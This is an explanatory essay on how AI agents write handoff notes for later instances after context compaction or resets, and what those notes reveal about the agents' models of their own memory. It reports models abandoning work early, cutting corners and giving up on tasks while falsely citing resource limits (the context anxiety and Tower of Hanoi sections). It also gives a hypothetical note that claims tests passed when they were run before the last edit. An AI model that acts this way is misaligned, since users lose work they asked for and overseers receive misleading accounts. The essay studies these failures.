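# Notes AI agents write for later instances without their memory, and what they show about the agents' self-models

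## Why agents write notes to themselves, and what the notes could show

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, such as opening files, running programs and searching the web. On a long task the agent periodically loses its working memory, and a later copy of the same model has to continue from notes that an earlier copy left. A bad note can waste hours of work. The notes are also evidence about how the agent represents its own memory, and how accurately, because anyone writing for a reader who doesn't share their memories needs some idea of what that reader will lack.

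### Working memory and how an agent loses it

A language model's lasting knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many copies of a model, called instances, can run from the same weights at once, each on its own task. They differ mainly in the text they are processing.

An instance's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, describes it as a "working memory", separate from what the model learned in training. It holds instructions, user messages, the contents of opened files, tool definitions and the model's own reasoning. Developers measure its size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The larger Claude models now hold a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's lesson for ordinary users, *How context affects Claude's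 performance and cost*. Even a single conversation depends on this text for its continuity, because the software that calls the model stores the conversation and sends all of it back with every new message, as Waites (2026) explains in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*.

Agents can read more text than their context windows hold. In *Context engineering*, Isabella He (2026) had an agent compare eight review documents on organisms used in ageing research. The documents were about 41,000 tokens each, or some 329,000 in total, which overflows the 200,000-token window of older models. They fit into a million-token window, but models recall the contents of a window less accurately as it fills, an effect that developers call context rot. This is a reason to clear space well before the limit, and the compaction tool described in *Context engineering* starts at 150,000 tokens by default.

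The harness clears space in the model's context. It is the software around the model that runs its tools, manages its context and stores its files. One method is compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary so that the session can continue. In the version that Anthropic's lesson describes, the application holds back the user's next message, asks the model to summarise everything so far, replaces the conversation with the summary, and then passes on the message. Isabella He calls compaction "lossy by design", and the summary may omit a detail that seems unimportant at the time but matters later.

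In a context reset, the harness clears the context window entirely and starts a fresh instance that has only what the earlier one saved outside the window. In an engineering post about agents that build whole applications, Anthropic says it preferred resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed "context anxiety", meaning that it wrapped up work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Compaction alone did not stop this behavior. Resets did, but they required a handoff document with enough detail for the next instance to pick up the work. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the behavior, so the engineers dropped the resets and ran each build as one long session with automatic compaction.

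After either compaction or a reset, a later instance (the reader) continues the task from text that an earlier instance (the writer) left behind. Both compaction summaries and saved files count as notes, and a handoff is the passing of unfinished work through a note. How much the reader loses depends on where the information was stored.

| Where the information is | After compaction | After a context reset |
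|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Saved files, including notes | Still there, if the reader opens them | Still there, if the reader opens them |
| State of the environment, such as edited code | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Full record of the session | Available only if the harness stores it | Available only if the harness stores it |
| Context alone | A summary takes its place | Gone |

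Much of what an agent understands about its task exists only in its context, such as why it rejected an approach, which of two files the user meant, or a suspicion it has not yet tested. Even if the agent writes these things down, a later instance may not see them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a file of notes to itself from previous sessions, but according to Anthropic's documentation, only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, load into the context. A full record can make up for a poor note if the agent can search it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores every event of a session in a log outside the context window and lets the agent fetch parts of it. Without such a log, the agent cannot reverse its choice of what to keep, and it has to choose before anyone knows what the later work will need.

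*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports that things in the environment can serve as external memory for reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward. The effect was unintentional, whereas an agent that writes a handoff note is trying to create such a memory. The paper leaves open whether agents can deliberately make artifacts that help them later.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, writes the whole arrangement as a pair of equations:

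$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t*, the model π, with weights θ, picks an action *a* based on its current input *x*, its goals *g* and what the reading procedure *R* retrieves from the stored memory *M*. The writing procedure *U* then updates the memory using the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward signal *r*. These two steps form a loop, because the model acts on the notes it retrieves and then writes the next one. An error in one note can therefore pass into later ones. According to the survey, one bad write can "pollute the store for many steps downstream".

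### Self-models, and a reasoner that cannot picture its own memory

A self-model is whatever in an agent represents facts about the agent and guides its behaviour accordingly, with or without consciousness or language. An agent that can describe how its context window works but ignores this when it acts does not have a working self-model on that point. Context anxiety is a plausible small example of a self-model, since the model's estimate of its remaining context, right or wrong, seems to have changed how it worked.

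An agent with a physicalist self-model represents itself as a physical process whose memory is stored in particular places and can be erased. Such an agent would prepare for a reset much as an engineer prepares to wipe a disk, by checking what is stored where and copying what matters.

The worry that an intelligent agent might lack this picture comes from work on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes how AIXI chooses its actions. AIXI starts with every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives a program *n* bits long the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so that simpler explanations count for more. It discards the programs that disagree with what it has observed. It then computes the expected reward of every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed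 horizon and takes the first action of the best sequence. In this setup, AIXI interacts with the world only by receiving observations and sending out actions, and no part of the world runs AIXI itself.

Bensinger (2020), in *Naturalized Induction*, calls reasoners of this type "Cartesian" because they assume a strict boundary between themselves and their environment. Naturalized induction is the unsolved problem of designing a reasoner that can treat itself as fully part of the world it reasons about. Bensinger's dialogue *The problem with AIXI* explains that AIXI computes each action from a complete history of its past actions and observations. That history is an input to the formula, not an object in any world AIXI considers, so AIXI has no hypothesis on which a falling anvil damages it. According to Bensinger, if someone attached a scanner that reported the state of AIXI's own transistors,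 AIXI would learn to predict the readings but remain just as confident that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories. Limiting the computation does not help much. Soares considers a reasoner that looks only at programs taking at most *t* steps per turn. Running that reasoner takes more than *t* steps per turn, so simulating any world that contains it does too, and the reasoner gives zero probability to its own existence.

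Hutter seems to have been less troubled. A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue, summarising a discussion with Hutter, reports the reply that an agent will form a self-model by watching itself act, as a person sees their own hand holding the pen. This is a reasonable answer for hands and cameras, but the commenter says it may not apply to the hardware that produces and stores the agent's own actions, which is the hardware that matters for memory.

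In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring mathematically model an agent whose memory is part of its environment, where outside events can alter it. The agent can prove that its history is false if it contains an action the agent would not have taken. But they also construct an environment that lets the history grow for some number of steps, cuts off the last half of those steps, changes the final remaining observation, and repeats. Every action left in the history is one the agent would have chosen, so the agent doesn't notice that it is forgetting more and more. A reliable clock would reveal the cuts, because the history would be too short for the time elapsed. Language-model agents get into a similar position without any deliberate deception. Waites describes one that denied having undergone compaction even though the summary was in its context window.

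*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same stuff. For an agent in Emmy's position, the future self "is just another part of the environment", so she cannot assume that it will share her goals or knowledge and has to arrange for that. Demski and Garrabrant mostly have in mind successors that are more intelligent than the agents that build them. The reader of a handoff note usually has the same weights as the writer and only lacks information, which ought to make the problem easier. The paper's example of planning a drive through an unfamiliar city still fits. The driver plans the route in advance and leaves the individual steps to a future self who can work them out. A good note similarly includes only what the reader cannot reconstruct.

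None of this shows that language models have AIXI's defect. AIXI cannot represent the possibility that its memory is damaged. A language model has learned from human writing, which is full of amnesia, lost notebooks and failed hard drives, and it can explain a context reset correctly when asked. If it has a similar blind spot, the cause must be something other than a missing hypothesis. Perhaps it has the knowledge but does not use it when it writes notes. Human writing might even encourage the mistake, because nearly all of it comes from people who can remember what they did earlier that day. This is a conjecture, but experiments on language models can test it. Such experiments were never possible on AIXI, because it cannot be built.

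### A note that its reader cannot use

Suppose a coding agent is fixing a web service that keeps dropping connections. It tries three fixes, discusses them with the user, and settles on one. It makes the change in one configuration file and confirms that the connections hold. Before it can make the same change in another file, its context runs low, so it leaves a note: "apply the fix we settled on to the second config". The harness then clears the context window. The next instance finds five configuration files and the remains of three fixes, and it cannot tell which fix or which file the note refers to.

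This note is under-specified, meaning that it lacks information the reader needs and cannot readily recover. The term doesn't imply a cause. One possible cause is the shared-memory assumption, which is writing as if the reader will remember what is only in the writer's context. The phrasing suggests this, because "we settled on" refers to a discussion the reader has no access to, and "second" depends on an order that existed only in the writer's session.

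The reader can also make mistakes. Suppose the note had named the fix and the file and said that all tests passed, but the writer had run the tests before its last edit. If the reader changes the live service because of that claim, when it could have rerun the tests in a minute, it shows over-trust, which means relying on a past record more than the record's reliability and the effort of checking justify. Suppose instead that the tests did pass and the version history confirms it. A reader that still repeats the afternoon's investigation because it did not see the work done makes the opposite mistake, needless distrust.

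These errors could show either a false self-model or a competence limit, a failure of skill that would occur even if the agent understood its own memory perfectly. The agent that wrote the note about the second config could have expected its reader to remember the discussion. It could equally have known that the reader would remember nothing, and misjudged what a stranger needs to be told. People often write notes like this to colleagues without believing that the colleagues share their memories. The trust errors are ambiguous in the same way. A reader may accept a false line because it mistakes the note for its own recollection, or because it is careless about checking any text, whoever wrote it.

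The harness can also cause a vague summary. The sample compaction prompt in Anthropic's lesson is a request to summarize everything that has happened so far in a conversation between a human and a model. It leaves out the fact that the reader will have only the summary. An agent that writes a vague one may have a false picture of its own memory, or it may have done roughly what it was asked.

The causes call for different remedies. If a writer wrongly expects its reader to remember, telling the writer what the reader will have might be enough to fix the note. In Waites's case, the agent answered correctly after one line was added giving the number of compactions so far. If the writer already knows what the reader will have but cannot pick out what a stranger would need, this reminder will help little, and better notes have to come from a better model, a better template, or a record the reader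 can search.

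## What a writer must know about its reader

An agent may write a bad note because it misunderstands how its memory works. To judge whether it did, we can compare the note with what an agent that understood its memory would have written, which depends on what the reader will and won't have.

### What the reader shares with the writer

Let W stand for the model's weights, C for the writer's context when it writes, E for the environment, and N for the note. The environment includes files, running programs, and people the agent can ask. The writer has W, C and E, while a later instance of the same model has W, N and a version of E that may have changed. A good note therefore contains the information in C that the reader is likely to need and cannot easily recover from W or E.

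Switching to a new instance need not in itself hurt performance. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), models played text games with hidden rules, with eight lives per game. In one condition, a single agent played all eight lives. In another, a fresh agent played each life after reading the complete record of screens and actions from the earlier ones. On the games where using notes had led to the largest losses, the fresh agents did about as well as the single agent for two models and slightly better for a third.

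Writers often spend space on what the reader could find for itself. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) studied context files, which give coding agents standing information about a repository, the folder that holds a project's code. Four agents were run with and without such files on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from lesser-known ones. Files written by the models raised costs by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others, with no significant difference in success. Most of these files included an overview of the repository, but agents did not reach the relevant code any sooner. Instructions did affect the agents' behavior. For example, agents used uv, a Python packaging tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. An agent can list a repository's folders with one command, but it can't as easily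 find out which tool the developers prefer.

This result may be partly because models know Python's tools well from training. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that context files might help more with rarer languages. A smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also detected no gain in correctness on three Python repositories.

### Which items are worth their length

A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, shows how these facts bear on a single item. Let *p* be the chance that the reader needs the item, *r* the cost of rediscovering it, and *c* the price of the space it takes up. The writer should include the item if

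$$p \times r > c$$

Suppose the agent repairing dropped connections had rejected one fix because it made the service run out of memory an hour into a test. The following numbers are invented. The reader has an even chance of considering the same fix again, so *p* = 0.5. Rediscovering the memory problem would take 40 steps, and a sentence about it uses the equivalent of 2 steps. The expected saving is 0.5 × 40 = 20 steps, ten times what the sentence uses, so the sentence belongs in the note. A writer that thinks the reader will remember the test sets *r* to zero, which makes the expected saving zero. It then leaves the sentence out, even if it judged *p* perfectly and writes well.

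The reader cannot rediscover some things no matter how hard it tries, such as a preference the user mentioned once. For these, *r* is the effort of asking the user again or the harm from guessing wrong.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured something close to *r* for whole notes. They interrupted coding agents partway through real repository tasks and had successors continue from the same files. When the model Qwen was both writer and reader, successors with only the files took a median of 99 events (model actions and tool results). A summary of the earlier work reduced this to 53 and typically added about 2,600 characters to the first prompt. The full log reduced it to 41 but typically added about 80,000 characters. The summary gave about four-fifths of the reduction with about a thirtieth of the text. Successors with only the files needed the most events, a median of 122,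 when the earlier agent had already seen a test fail and started to respond. The edited files did not show what had failed or why the code had changed. The effect on the number of tasks solved was smaller, and for Qwen's summaries it was not statistically significant.

People seem to make a similar trade-off. Gray, Sims and colleagues argue in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* that people divide a task between memory and looking things up according to the time each takes. A standard model of human recall uses a rule of the same form. Schooler explains in *How Forgetting Aids Homo Ignorans* that the memory system stops searching once the chance that a memory is relevant, multiplied by the gain from having it, falls below the effort of retrieving it. But a person recalling something already knows the current situation, while the writer of a note has to estimate *p* before the situation arises.

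This makes *p* the hardest term to get right. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) treats compaction as a trade-off between the size of a memory and the errors it causes later. It points out that no method can measure those errors when it compresses, so methods use substitutes, such as a model's own judgement of what seems important. According to *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), this can preserve vivid details that affect no decision and lose dull distinctions that do. The same paper proves that dividing a limited memory optimally is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The rule above avoids this difficulty by treating items separately, but real items interact. For example, the name of a fix may be useless without the name of the file it applies to.

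The quantity *c* includes the work of writing the note and the work of reading it, as well as storage. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) reports an experiment in which an agent migrating 200 data tables paused for a long job and later resumed. Resuming from a good note took a prompt of 639 tokens, against 8,308 for the full history. But when the tokens used to write the note were included, the total was 10,978, against 9,401 for resuming from the history. At those rates, the note saves tokens overall only if the agent resumes from it more than once.

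The rule also ignores the harm an item can do. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a small model summarised sessions in which one inconspicuous rule, such as a rate or an exemption, determined a sum of money. A second model then had to work out the sum from the summary. It repeated a wrong figure in up to 39% of trials with ordinary summaries, but always declined to answer when it had no memory. When the first model was told to keep whatever a reader would need to recompute the answer, its summaries were shorter and the second model recovered the answer in 56% to 82% of trials. If a conclusion is easy to derive again, a writer may do better to record the rule behind it instead.

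### A driver who knows that he will forget

Game theorists have studied decision makers who lose information over time. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes an absentminded driver who has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home. Getting home is worth 4, the first exit leads to a bad area worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel worth 1. At each exit, the driver cannot tell whether he has already passed one. If he always drives on, he gets 1. His best plan is to leave at each exit with probability 1/3, which gives him 4/3 on average.

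Piccione and Rubinstein do not allow the driver any external memory aid, which lets them set aside the question of how much memory is worth acquiring. If he could mark the dashboard as he passes the first exit, he would get home every time, and his expected payoff would rise by 8/3, from 4/3 to 4. But he has a reason to make the mark only if he knows he will lose count, because a driver who expects to remember will plan to count the exits instead.

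The same paper mentions Isbell's older reading, in which the forgetful decision maker is an organisation of many agents who have the same interests and act at different times. This fits successive instances of a model rather well, and it turns forgetting into a communication problem. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) adds that imperfect recall is easier to model for AI agents than for people, because it is clear what an AI agent will and will not remember. This is clear to someone who knows the harness, but the agent itself may not know.

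### What each false belief would do to a note

A writer can be wrong about any part of the arrangement, and each mistake should leave its own kind of fault.

| What the writer wrongly believes | Error to expect |
|---|---|
| Context persists as human memory does | It leaves out what is only in C, or gives a reminder in place of the fact |
| The reader shares nothing, not even general knowledge | It explains what the reader knows from W, and useful items lose their space |
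| The environment will not change | It relies on files or programs that may vanish, and records passing states as lasting facts |
| The context limit is nearer than it is | It stops early and hands over work it could have finished |
| The context limit is further away than it is | It writes too late, in a hurry, or not at all |
| The reader is a different kind of system | It writes for abilities and knowledge that the reader does not have |

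The belief that context persists should affect what an agent records, as well as making its notes shorter. People forget gradually, and a cue can bring back a whole episode, so a shopping list can say "the thing for Anna". People also tend to write down what they expect to lose, such as a phone number, and trust themselves to remember the main events. An agent that assumed its own memory worked this way might carefully record a port number and leave out the argument that settled the design. *Graceful forgetting* (2025) quotes a definition of memory as "a message that we send to our future self", but finds the comparison strained because people keep squeezing new information into an old message and never encode it at one moment. An agent facing a reset does have to write its message at one moment, while its full context is still available.

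The opposite mistake, assuming that the reader shares nothing, may come partly from the prompt. The summarisation prompt in *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) asks for a text from which "another assistant, who cannot see it" can continue the conversation. This is accurate about C but doesn't indicate that the reader may share W. The compaction prompts in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) tell the writer that its context will be reset and that the summary is for its own use. The memory file in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) comes closest to a full description of the reader, with a header that tells the agent to imagine its future self reading the file "with none of the context you have now". An agent can also make both mistakes in one note, for example by explaining what a Git branch is but forgetting to name the branch.

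A writer who believes that E will not change can make a note too short or too long. It may leave a result in a temporary file instead of in the note, expecting the file to be there later, or record the status of a job that will have finished before anyone reads the note. The header in *Is this machine playing?* includes a warning against recording facts that will soon be stale, such as the agent's position. Where a fact might change, the writer can also record how to check it. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models whose experience of a tool was out of date. Agents that had done an earlier task themselves read back the stored result of their first write in 30% of runs and succeeded in 46%. Agents given a hand-written history that included this check copied it, reading back the result in 84% of runs and succeeding in 88%. With the check removed from the history, they read back the result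 in 17% and succeeded in 58%. These were histories, not notes, but the results suggest that a reader picks up procedures as well as facts.

An agent's mistakes about its context limit affect when it writes its notes, and therefore what it knows at that point. The "context anxiety" that Anthropic saw in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is consistent with an agent that thinks its limit is closer than it is. If an agent stops halfway through a test, it has no result to pass on, however well it understands its reader. An agent that overestimates its remaining room may be in the middle of an edit when the harness compacts its context.

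An agent that mistakes its reader for a human manager might write a progress report with little about the next command to run, and suggest a phone call. If it mistakes the reader for a much weaker program, it might spell out steps that any instance of its own model would take without being told.

### Notes to the same model

*The act of remembering* (2020) describes an agent without memory that has to press a button to deal with a force it cannot observe, and then fetch a cookie. The agent can solve the task perfectly if it can set a single bit to record that it has pressed the button. One bit is enough because the same policy writes and reads it, whereas a different reader would need to be told what the bit meant.

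Two instances of a language model share much more than a convention about one bit, so the writer can leave out background that a stranger would need. It can name a standard algorithm without explaining it, and can expect the reader to draw the obvious inference from an error message. But they share only what is in W. A nickname the writer gave a bug an hour ago exists only in C, so the reader will not recognise it. *Memory Is Communication* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern from preliminary games in which one player describes a target to another. Successful messages were shorter when targets repeated, but not when a hidden cyclic rule made the target predictable, perhaps because common ground shortens a message only if the players notice it.

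Shared weights also help the writer to estimate *r*. If it took 40 steps to find a cause, a fresh instance with the same tools will probably need about as many. Shared weights should raise *p* for the writer's own mistakes too, because a copy of the model is likely to try the same wrong approach. A note to the same model can therefore give little background, but it should describe dead ends in detail.

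It is less clear whether models benefit more from notes written by the same model. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents benefited from memories written by other models, but consistently did better with their own. Goyal and Ray's *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) got a mixed result from two small models, Llama and Qwen, which answered questions from notes on 48 invented histories. When the models used each other's notes instead of their own, Qwen's accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points and Llama's rose by 9.9, probably because Qwen wrote fuller notes. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, and Llama's kept 64.5%. In KC and Budathoki's experiments, summaries by Qwen reduced the work of a third model, Devstral, by 30%, compared with 23% for Devstral's own summaries, though the interrupted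 tasks were not identical.

These comparisons vary which model writes the note, so they don't show how much a writer could safely cut if it knew its reader was a copy. On this evidence, shared weights are a reason to omit what W supplies, but they don't make up for missing detail in a note.

### Other causes of the same omission

A writer may omit a fact because it misjudged *p*, not because it set *r* to zero. In Hunt and colleagues' migration experiment, the writer knew from its instructions that the reader would have no access to its conversation. The reader needed four facts: the job's identifier, the number of tables already migrated, the next table, and a setting the writer had discovered along the way. The reader answered all four questions correctly in 20 of 20 runs after 10 tables, 15 after 50 tables, and 1 after 200. In 17 of those last 19 failures, only the number of migrated tables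 was missing. When the instructions listed the four facts, all 20 runs succeeded at every length.

A writer that expected its reader to remember everything would have had no reason to record the other three facts either, so a misjudged *p* is the more natural explanation. A mistake about *r* is still possible. The count was easy to work out from the history the writer still had but impossible to recover without it, and the writer may have judged the difficulty of recovering it from its own position, despite having been told about the reader's.

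An agent can also choose the right information for a note but word it in a way that its reader cannot use. Liu's team prepared notes of up to 300 characters to explain the hidden rules of its games. Several of these notes stated every rule but still failed a test with a model until someone reworded them.

A note may also leave out a fact because the writer never knew it. Some of Liu's games had rules that took several lives to work out, so an agent that had played one life could not put such a rule in its note, even with a perfect self-model.

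*AppSci-Bench* (2026) separates some of these causes in a setting where no agent loses its memory. A coordinating agent delegates coding to sub-agents that see only what it writes to them and the files in the workspace. The finished program has to use certain field names. When one is missing, the researchers can tell whether the coordinator never obtained it, had it but did not send it, or sent it to a sub-agent that failed to use it. Since the coordinator faces no reset, its omissions cannot come from a mistaken belief that its memories will survive one. It may still have overlooked that the sub-agent could not see its context, or have known this and thought the name unimportant. The omission looks the same in either case, and only an experiment that changes what the writer believes about its reader could distinguish them.

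## What agents believe about losing their memory

Whether a language model remembers anything depends on the product around it as well as on the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes three kinds of memory, which are the weights, the context, and outside stores such as logs, profiles and documents. The product may copy parts of these stores back into the prompt. The paper also describes two popular mistakes, believing that a chat assistant learns from every conversation and remembers its users, and believing that it remembers nothing at all. People often call language models "stateless", but on this account the word means only that the weights don't change during use.

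An agent can't work out its own situation from general knowledge of language models alone. It also has to know whether its harness saves files, whether anything will load those files later, and when the harness will clear the context window.

### What models say about their own past

The agent that Waites questioned made this kind of mistake. Waites was testing a compaction system and had set its threshold to zero, so a single message triggered compaction. The agent explained accurately what compaction is but said it had not happened yet. It agreed its window contained a context summary and described it correctly. When Waites asked how the summary had got there, the agent said the system had supplied it at the start of the conversation, as a "briefing or recap".

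Waites thinks the agent got this wrong because compaction happens between turns and erases the evidence of itself. To recognise the summary as a sign of compaction, the agent would have to remember a time before the summary was there. Its answer was understandable, since the system had supplied the summary, but it didn't know that its own context had been compacted. Once Waites added a count of compactions to the prompt, it answered correctly. This is one anecdote about an unnamed model, but it shows that an agent can understand compaction in general and still be wrong about whether it has undergone it.

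Models can also lose information without compaction, because many of them reason in text before they answer and some software later deletes that reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation, its programming interface (API) by default removes earlier reasoning at the next user message for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other older models, but keeps it for Opus 4.5 and most models since. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes another case, in which the API drops the model's stored reasoning if a developer edits an earlier part of the conversation. The model may then use extra tokens repeating work. An agent that expects to keep its private reasoning would therefore be right in only some of these systems.

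Models have trouble holding information in mind that isn't in their context. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models can keep a hidden value over several turns without writing it down, as a person does when thinking of a number. In one experiment, modelled on magic tricks, the models had to track a hidden value through a series of transformations. As constraints on a hidden value accumulated, the models drifted and contradicted themselves. If a model claims to be keeping something in mind that appears nowhere in its context, the claim is probably false.

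*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found chat logs in which users referred to earlier conversations as if the model could see them. One user asked whether the model remembered their last conversation, and the model indicated that it could not. Another explained that their laptop had died during a conversation about physics, and the model offered to continue that conversation. In a third case, the model asked for more detail without mentioning that it had no memory of the problem. The models gave different impressions of their memory, but we can't tell from these cases how often models are wrong about it, because the study was about users' beliefs and an offer to continue may be mere politeness.

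Promises about the future are harder to judge. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) points out that a model will not recall its earlier commitments unless someone puts them back into its context. "I'll remember that" is true beyond the current context only if something saves the information and a later instance loads it. "I'll check again in an hour" is true only if some software calls the model again in an hour. The model may also be unable to detect that the hour has passed. Waites notes that if a user leaves for two hours between messages, no time passes from the agent's point of view unless the harness supplies a clock. Because the same promise can be honest in one product and false in another, anyone counting false promises has to know which tools the model had.

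### Context anxiety

The best-documented case of a model acting on a belief about its own memory is what developers call context anxiety. In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025), a *Fortune* article, reports that Cognition described Sonnet 4.5 as the first model to be aware of its own context window. Cognition found that near the end of the window, the model summarised its work without being asked, took more notes for itself and made quicker decisions. Sometimes it cut corners or left a task unfinished although it had plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained and was "very precise about these wrong estimates".

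Cognition's remedy is good evidence that the belief caused the shortcuts. The company switched on a mode with a million-token window but capped actual use at 200,000 tokens, the size of the model's ordinary window. The model then worked normally again. It could use no more space than before, so neither a real shortage of space nor context rot can explain the shortcuts. The change raised only the limit that the model had reason to expect. Nolan's article gives no figures for how often the shortcuts occurred before and after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown.

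The remedy replaced one false belief with another, that the agent has a million tokens when its limit is 200,000. An agent with this belief has no reason to save its work as it approaches the limit, so the harness has to prompt it for notes at the right time. Cognition said developers now had to plan for when the model "will naturally want to summarize versus when we need to intervene".

Sonnet 4.5 underestimated its remaining space even though Anthropic's API supplies the correct number. The system prompt contains the total size of the context window, and after each tool call the API adds a line with the number of tokens used and remaining. Anthropic calls this context awareness, and only Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have it. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that these updates did not reach the model in Cognition's setup or that the model misjudged how much it had used since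 the last one.

Anthropic met the same problem in its own harness for building applications. As the first section described, resets solved it and compaction alone did not. According to Anthropic, compaction preserves continuity and so does not give the agent a clean slate. Compaction frees most of the context window, so the problem's persistence suggests that the model was reacting to more than the space it had left. Something in the summary may have led the model to keep its old belief, such as signs that the session had been long or that the work was nearly over. However, the resets made the harness more complicated, used more tokens and added delays.

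Anthropic says in one account that the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, "largely removed" the behaviour, and in another that the behaviour was "gone" and the resets had become "dead weight". It credits the new model in both, but there may be another cause. According to the documentation, Opus 4.5 does not receive the running token counts, at least under the current rules. If this was already so when Anthropic ran its builds, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 differed in the information in their prompts as well as in their training. Anthropic does not connect the counts with context anxiety. A developer could test the connection by giving Opus 4.5 the counts or withholding them from Sonnet 4.5.

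### Giving up on puzzles that would have fitted

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured a related behaviour in six models. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the researchers knew in advance how long each answer had to be. Their 270 problems needed between 7 and 4,095 moves, all well within the models' token limits.

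A panel of language models read the reasoning behind each attempt and looked for statements such as "exceeds my capacity". The researchers called a failure anxiety-driven if the tested model gave up and blamed a lack of resources, and capability-driven if it tried and got the answer wrong.

| Model | Share of failures that were anxiety-driven |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
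| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5 ranks near the bottom, although the term "context anxiety" was coined to describe its behaviour. This is probably because the study measured a different belief. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 misjudged how much space it had left, while the puzzles tested whether a model thought the solution would need too much space. A single puzzle does not fill Sonnet 4.5's 200,000-token window.

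To test the second belief directly, Igbinedion and colleagues asked each model, after it had finished, how many tokens it thought the solution had required. They then calculated

$$T = \frac{\text{estimated tokens}}{\text{actual tokens}}$$

so that a value above 1 means an overestimate. When models had expressed anxiety, their estimates were about 24% too high. When they had not, the estimates were about 19% too low. The researchers also compared attempts while controlling for the model and the number of disks. Anxiety went with accuracy 15.3 percentage points lower, and correct answers that included anxious reasoning were 54% longer than those that didn't.

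Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that models give up because they overestimate what a task requires. But the models made their estimates after they had answered or given up, which weakens this conclusion. A model that had just complained about the length of a task may have named a high number to be consistent. A model might also cite a token limit because it is reluctant to write out 4,095 moves. In either case, the stated belief would not have caused it to stop. Cognition's change to the window is better evidence of a cause, even though Cognition gave no numbers, because it altered what the model had reason to believe and the behaviour then changed.

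The same study shows that training can change the behaviour. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on correct solutions without anxious statements. The training puzzles all had an even number of disks, and the test puzzles had an odd number.

| Disks | Anxiety before training | Anxiety after training | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
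| 3 | 5% | 2% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 28% | 12% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| 7 | 63% | 34% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

When the researchers included correct solutions with anxious reasoning in the training set, accuracy on five disks fell to 46.7%, so the choice of examples mattered. The trained model complained about its limits much less often, but it still failed on seven disks more than nine times in ten. An agent can have a false belief about its resources and also lack skill, and removing the belief may reveal the lack of skill.

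### How developers supply the missing belief

A developer who doesn't trust a model's beliefs about its memory can write the facts into the prompt. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a tool that lets Claude keep files in a directory that persists between conversations. When an application includes this tool, the API adds an instruction to the system prompt for the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else and to record its "status / progress / thoughts etc" as it works. The instruction includes the warning "ASSUME INTERRUPTION: Your context window might be reset at any moment", followed by a statement that the model risks losing any progress it has not recorded in the directory.

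The instruction addresses the false belief that would harm a note most, that the context will persist. It also works for a model that is bad at judging how much space remains, because a model that expects a reset at any moment doesn't need to predict when one will come. It gives less guidance on what a good note contains, and doesn't describe the reader or explain that the reader will have none of the writer's context. The coding agent in the first section could have followed the instruction and still written "apply the fix we settled on to the second config".

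The instruction is also a precaution that may not describe the agent's real situation. Some applications that include the tool may never reset the context. The application stores the files, so they last only if the developer arranges it, and a later conversation can read them only if the application gives it access to the same store. An agent that believes its notes are safe is assuming that the developer has done both, without having seen the code.

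For software projects that take several sessions, Anthropic recommends that the first session create a progress log, a checklist of features and a reference to any script that starts the project. Later sessions read these files at the start, update the log at the end, and mark a feature as complete only after testing it end to end. Because the items to fill in are fixed, an agent can leave a usable note even if it has not thought much about who will read it.

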